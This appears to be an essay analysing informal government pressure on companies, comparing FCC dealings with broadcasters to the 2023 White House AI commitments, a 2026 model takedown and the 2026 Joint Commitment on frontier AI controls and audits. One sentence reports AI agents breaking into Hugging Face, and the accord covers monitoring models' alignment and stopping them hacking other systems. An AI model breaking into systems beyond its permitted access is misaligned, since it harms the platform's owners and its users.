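His example is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Some children had swallowed such magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked sellers to stop selling these toys and recall them. Eleven firms agreed. Maxfield & Oberton, which made Buckyballs, did not, and agency staff contacted its retailers, several of which dropped the product. The company submitted its own safety plan on the day of the agency's deadline, and the agency filed a formal complaint the next morning. The company had closed by December, before anyone had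 ruled on whether the toy was unsafe.

The case is good evidence against Wu's claim that a company can simply refuse, because Maxfield & Oberton did refuse and its retailers gave in anyway. It is weaker evidence that threats alone destroyed the company, since the agency was also seeking a recall through a formal case. Brito calculates about one injury per 100,000 sets, but he counts only the 22 incidents the agency alleged, and there may have been others. Still, the formal process might have ended differently, because Zen Magnets, the other firm that held out, kept fighting, and in 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the ban the agency had by then adopted.

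Wu and Brito also disagree about whether to trust regulators. Wu admits that his argument "relies on faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest". Brito says that economists have largely abandoned this faith. That alone can't settle the matter, because a regulator who serves the wrong interests will write bad rules as well as make bad threats. Brito's better point is that a regulator who writes a rule must publish her reasons and answer objections. Wu wants threats to bring public input into a young industry, but a private meeting gives the public no input. A speech is a little better because others can hear it and disagree.

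Brito's central objection is about the rule of law. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that a government should act by rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its power and plan accordingly. Formal rules can be vague too, as broadcasters knew, so they don't always make a government predictable. But one of Wu's own examples supports Brito. In 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, announced four "Internet Freedoms" in a speech. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to stop and pay $15,000, without admitting that the FCC had authority over the matter. In a 2010 case about Comcast, an appeals court held that the FCC had lacked the power to enforce a policy based largely on Powell's principles.

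Wu says that agencies should not use threats to get around limits set by Congress, but his own example of a good threat seems to fail that standard. Madison River had strong reasons to settle, so no court tested the FCC's authority until a company with more money refused to comply. Wu's limits on threats may be sensible, but he relies largely on regulators to enforce them against themselves.

Álvarez Ugarte accepts more informal pressure than Brito does, because regulation always begins with officials saying what they want, and he doubts that judges can reliably separate persuasion from coercion. He proposes that officials keep and regularly disclose records of their contacts with companies. This would help people in the position of the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who need to know which official asked for what, but it would do much less about a company that prefers to agree.

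## How well the comparison fits the AI commitments

No AI company needed a federal licence to release a model in 2023, so the White House had nothing like the FCC's power over a television station. But the government had other ways to hurt an AI company, and the FCC's pressure didn't come only from its control of licences. The table compares the broadcast practice with the 2023 commitments.

| Feature | FCC and broadcasters | 2023 commitments |
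|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Licence renewals, merger approvals | Investigations, procurement, the Defense Production Act, promised legislation |
| Threat | Anything from a hint to an open warning | None on record |
| Request | Mostly changes to programmes | Mostly testing, security and disclosure |
| Companies' own interest | Mixed; NBC already did most of what Wiley wanted | Strong for the leading developers, weaker for the rest |
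| Review | Usually no order to challenge | No order to challenge, but a public text and possible FTC action over broken promises |

### Why the companies signed

The White House had weaker tools than the FCC, which decided license renewals itself. Congress would have had to pass any legislation, and the FTC has to show that a company broke the law. Losing federal contracts would have hurt Palantir, which gets much of its revenue from government, far more than Inflection, a start-up with a consumer chatbot.

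Furchtgott-Roth, who sat on the FCC from 1997 to 2001, nevertheless thinks the companies had little choice. He and Arner call the pledges "artificial regulation". They argue that the White House planned the agreement and brought the executives to Washington, which it would not have needed to do if the executives had been willing to sign. They think it fair to assume that officials "may have threatened actions if a company refused to sign", but give no example of a threat.

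Their own article hints at another reason for the trip. Willing companies could have signed online, they write, assuming that this "wouldn't invite antitrust questions". But rivals that agree on how to test and release products might well raise such questions, and a president's invitation gives them some cover. The companies may also have wanted everyone to move together, as CBS did in 1974, because a developer that spends months testing a model can lose customers to one that doesn't.

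None of this rules out pressure. A company can want to do something and also be afraid to refuse, as NBC seems to have been in 1974.

The two cases differ most in what the government asked for. The FCC wanted certain songs, jokes and dramas off the air, while most of the 2023 commitments were safety and security measures, such as testing, protection against theft and rewards for finding flaws. A House Judiciary Committee report of December 2024 nevertheless argued that the Biden administration's dealings with AI companies could lead to censorship. The best support for that in the 2023 text is the promise of research on avoiding "harmful bias and discrimination". An official who decides what counts as harmful bias could influence what a chatbot tells millions of people, and the phrase is about as vague as the "public interest" standard for broadcasters. But the FCC could interpret its standard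 whenever a licence came up for renewal, while no official had a similar occasion to tell OpenAI what bias meant.

Other critics thought the pledges too weak. Kelley Drye reports that advocacy groups and some members of Congress welcomed them as a first step but wanted enforceable guardrails. The Center for Data Innovation, which liked the pledges as soft law, urged the administration to persuade the European Union to follow the American example instead of adopting heavy regulation such as its proposed AI Act. The White House called the pledges a bridge to regulation, but the Center hoped they could take its place. If the companies shared that hope, they had a motive for signing other than fear of reprisal, although wanting to head off a law is also a response to government power.

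### Enforcing the promises

Signing could itself have legal consequences, since the FTC might treat a broken pledge as deception. Kelley Drye points out that the agency has brought such cases over voluntary schemes before. It pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and has challenged claims of compliance with self-regulatory advertising principles.

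Vague wording protects a company only partly, because the FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer. Several signatories repeated the promises on their own websites. Kelley Drye considered the promises to test models and report their limitations specific enough to enforce immediately. State authorities have almost identical powers, so a company could face a case even if the FTC did nothing.

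A deception case is about whether a company told consumers the truth. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner miss this when they object that the FTC was not a party to the agreement and has no authority over its subject matter. They make a stronger point when they cite the Washington Post's observation that the pledges lack deadlines and reporting requirements. Without deadlines, it would be hard to say when a company had failed to "work toward" something.

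The Post also quoted an unnamed FTC official who thought that departing from the pledges might count as deception. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner treat this as a threat, but it would have been an odd way to get signatures, because it would apply only to companies that signed. It does show how one-sided the arrangement was, since the FTC could pursue a company for breaking its pledges, but the company had no matching claim against an official who privately asked for more, or who hinted at gentle rules and then backed harsh ones.

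In October 2023, Biden's executive order turned some of the July pledges into legal duties. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The exception was a duty, based on the Defense Production Act, to report red-team results and the protection of model weights, both of which the pledges had covered.

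A company could read the requirement imposed under the Act and contest it in court. In 1975, by contrast, the FCC relied on the family hour instead of a rule. The order's legal duties lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked it.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

If the AI companies had feared the government, one would expect them to keep their promises and make sure officials noticed, much as nervous radio stations went beyond the FCC's notice on drug lyrics. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises.

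The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding flaws. They scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 480 pairings of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met that part of the commitment.

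The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September signatories.

Results also varied by promise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but many companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models. The eight that make such models averaged 84%.

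A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights, so those scores may be a poor measure of their actual security. The low score for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it.

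Even with these limits, the scores don't look much like the result of companies fearing the government. Palantir, which has government contracts, scored 37%, though this is weak evidence because parts of the list are better suited to companies that build large models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing safety information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. If the White House had been pressuring companies, it would presumably have wanted such access for itself, although some sharing may have stayed secret.

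Self-interest explains the scores better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' business practices more closely. Every company reported what its models can do, which also serves as advertising.

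But a company might have signed in July 2023 because it feared the president, then neglected its commitments when it saw that nobody was checking. The study also doesn't show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against continuing pressure than against pressure to sign. They also count against calling the pledges regulation in disguise, since companies could leave so much undocumented for more than a year without visible penalty.

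### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's Fable

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that asks developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. He had abolished a similar review 17 months earlier, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A draft of the order proposed a 90-day window. Consultant Craig McDonogh, cited by PPC Land, says Trump delayed signing the draft after objections from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The final order asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it, Fortune (2026) reported. Up to this point, the process looks like a negotiation that the companies largely won.

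Within two weeks the government had forced Anthropic to take down its Fable model. In remarks to Politico that appear in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Thierer said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". He objected to "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models off the global market "late on a Friday afternoon" because certain officials demanded it. He said it was now clear that the government's plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". Others who spoke to Politico saw the takedown as a strong sign that the government would require licences for new AI systems, even though the order said otherwise.

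This is much better evidence for Thierer's view than anything from 2023. A government that can remove a model from the market has something close to the FCC's power over a station. Other developers can see what happened to Anthropic, so nobody needs to warn them. A company that would rather not submit its next model for review has to consider that the same could happen to it.

The review applies to models before release, and Fable was already out, so the takedown doesn't show that officials would punish a company for declining a review. If officials used a formal order, Anthropic could have challenged it, and the takedown was ordinary compulsion. Only the effect on other companies would then be regulation by raised eyebrow. Thierer's reference to unfavoured actors suggests retaliation, as in the ABC case, but his remarks are an interpretation of the administration's motives, not evidence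 of them.

The episode is also a reason to be careful with companies' friendly statements. On 2 June Anthropic called the order "an important step" and said it looked forward to working with the White House. A company that needs officials' goodwill will probably say such things whether or not it feels pressured, and the same applies to the executives who praised the commitments in 2023.

According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on Goryachev's own blog (2026), the White House went over the finished testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, and the administration kept the framework private, unlike the 2023 commitments, which anyone could read and complain about. There may be sound security reasons for the secrecy, but it keeps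 outsiders from knowing which models the framework covers. If a company declined a review and later ran into trouble with an agency, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the two were connected.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls by its other title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

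The accord has four points. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). It is to give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. It is to bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

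It is hard to see this accord as a concession made to avoid regulation. On the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, and the accord says only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". In 2023, by contrast, Biden announced the pledges and promised an executive order in the same speech.

The companies had their own reasons to sign, too. OpenAI was facing a class action over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A good report from an outside auditor would help either company. As Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were also already doing some of what they agreed to do, or had already promised to do it.

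On the other hand, Amodei was signing an agreement with a president whose administration had forced his company to withdraw a model in June. The other five executives presumably knew about the withdrawal. Under *Vullo*, courts must read an official's request in context, and the withdrawal was part of that context, though it doesn't prove that anyone signed out of fear. A First Amendment claim would fail anyway if the request was only for controls and audits, because those are not speech.

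Most criticism of the accord has been that it demands too little. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulation standard, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made a similar complaint about an earlier Trump policy framework, writing that power "does not regulate itself". In 2023 Furchtgott-Roth, another former member of the FCC, worried instead that the White House was pressing companies too hard.

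The audit provision supports Wheeler's argument. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or keep the worst risks outside the audit, and still say it had kept its promise. This gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and stands to gain from stricter standards.

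Vague terms helped the FCC because the commission decided afterwards what they meant, whereas the companies interpret the terms of the Joint Commitment themselves. That could change, since Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. If those people start telling companies in private which auditors and controls are good enough, the accord will much more closely resemble how the FCC dealt with broadcasters.
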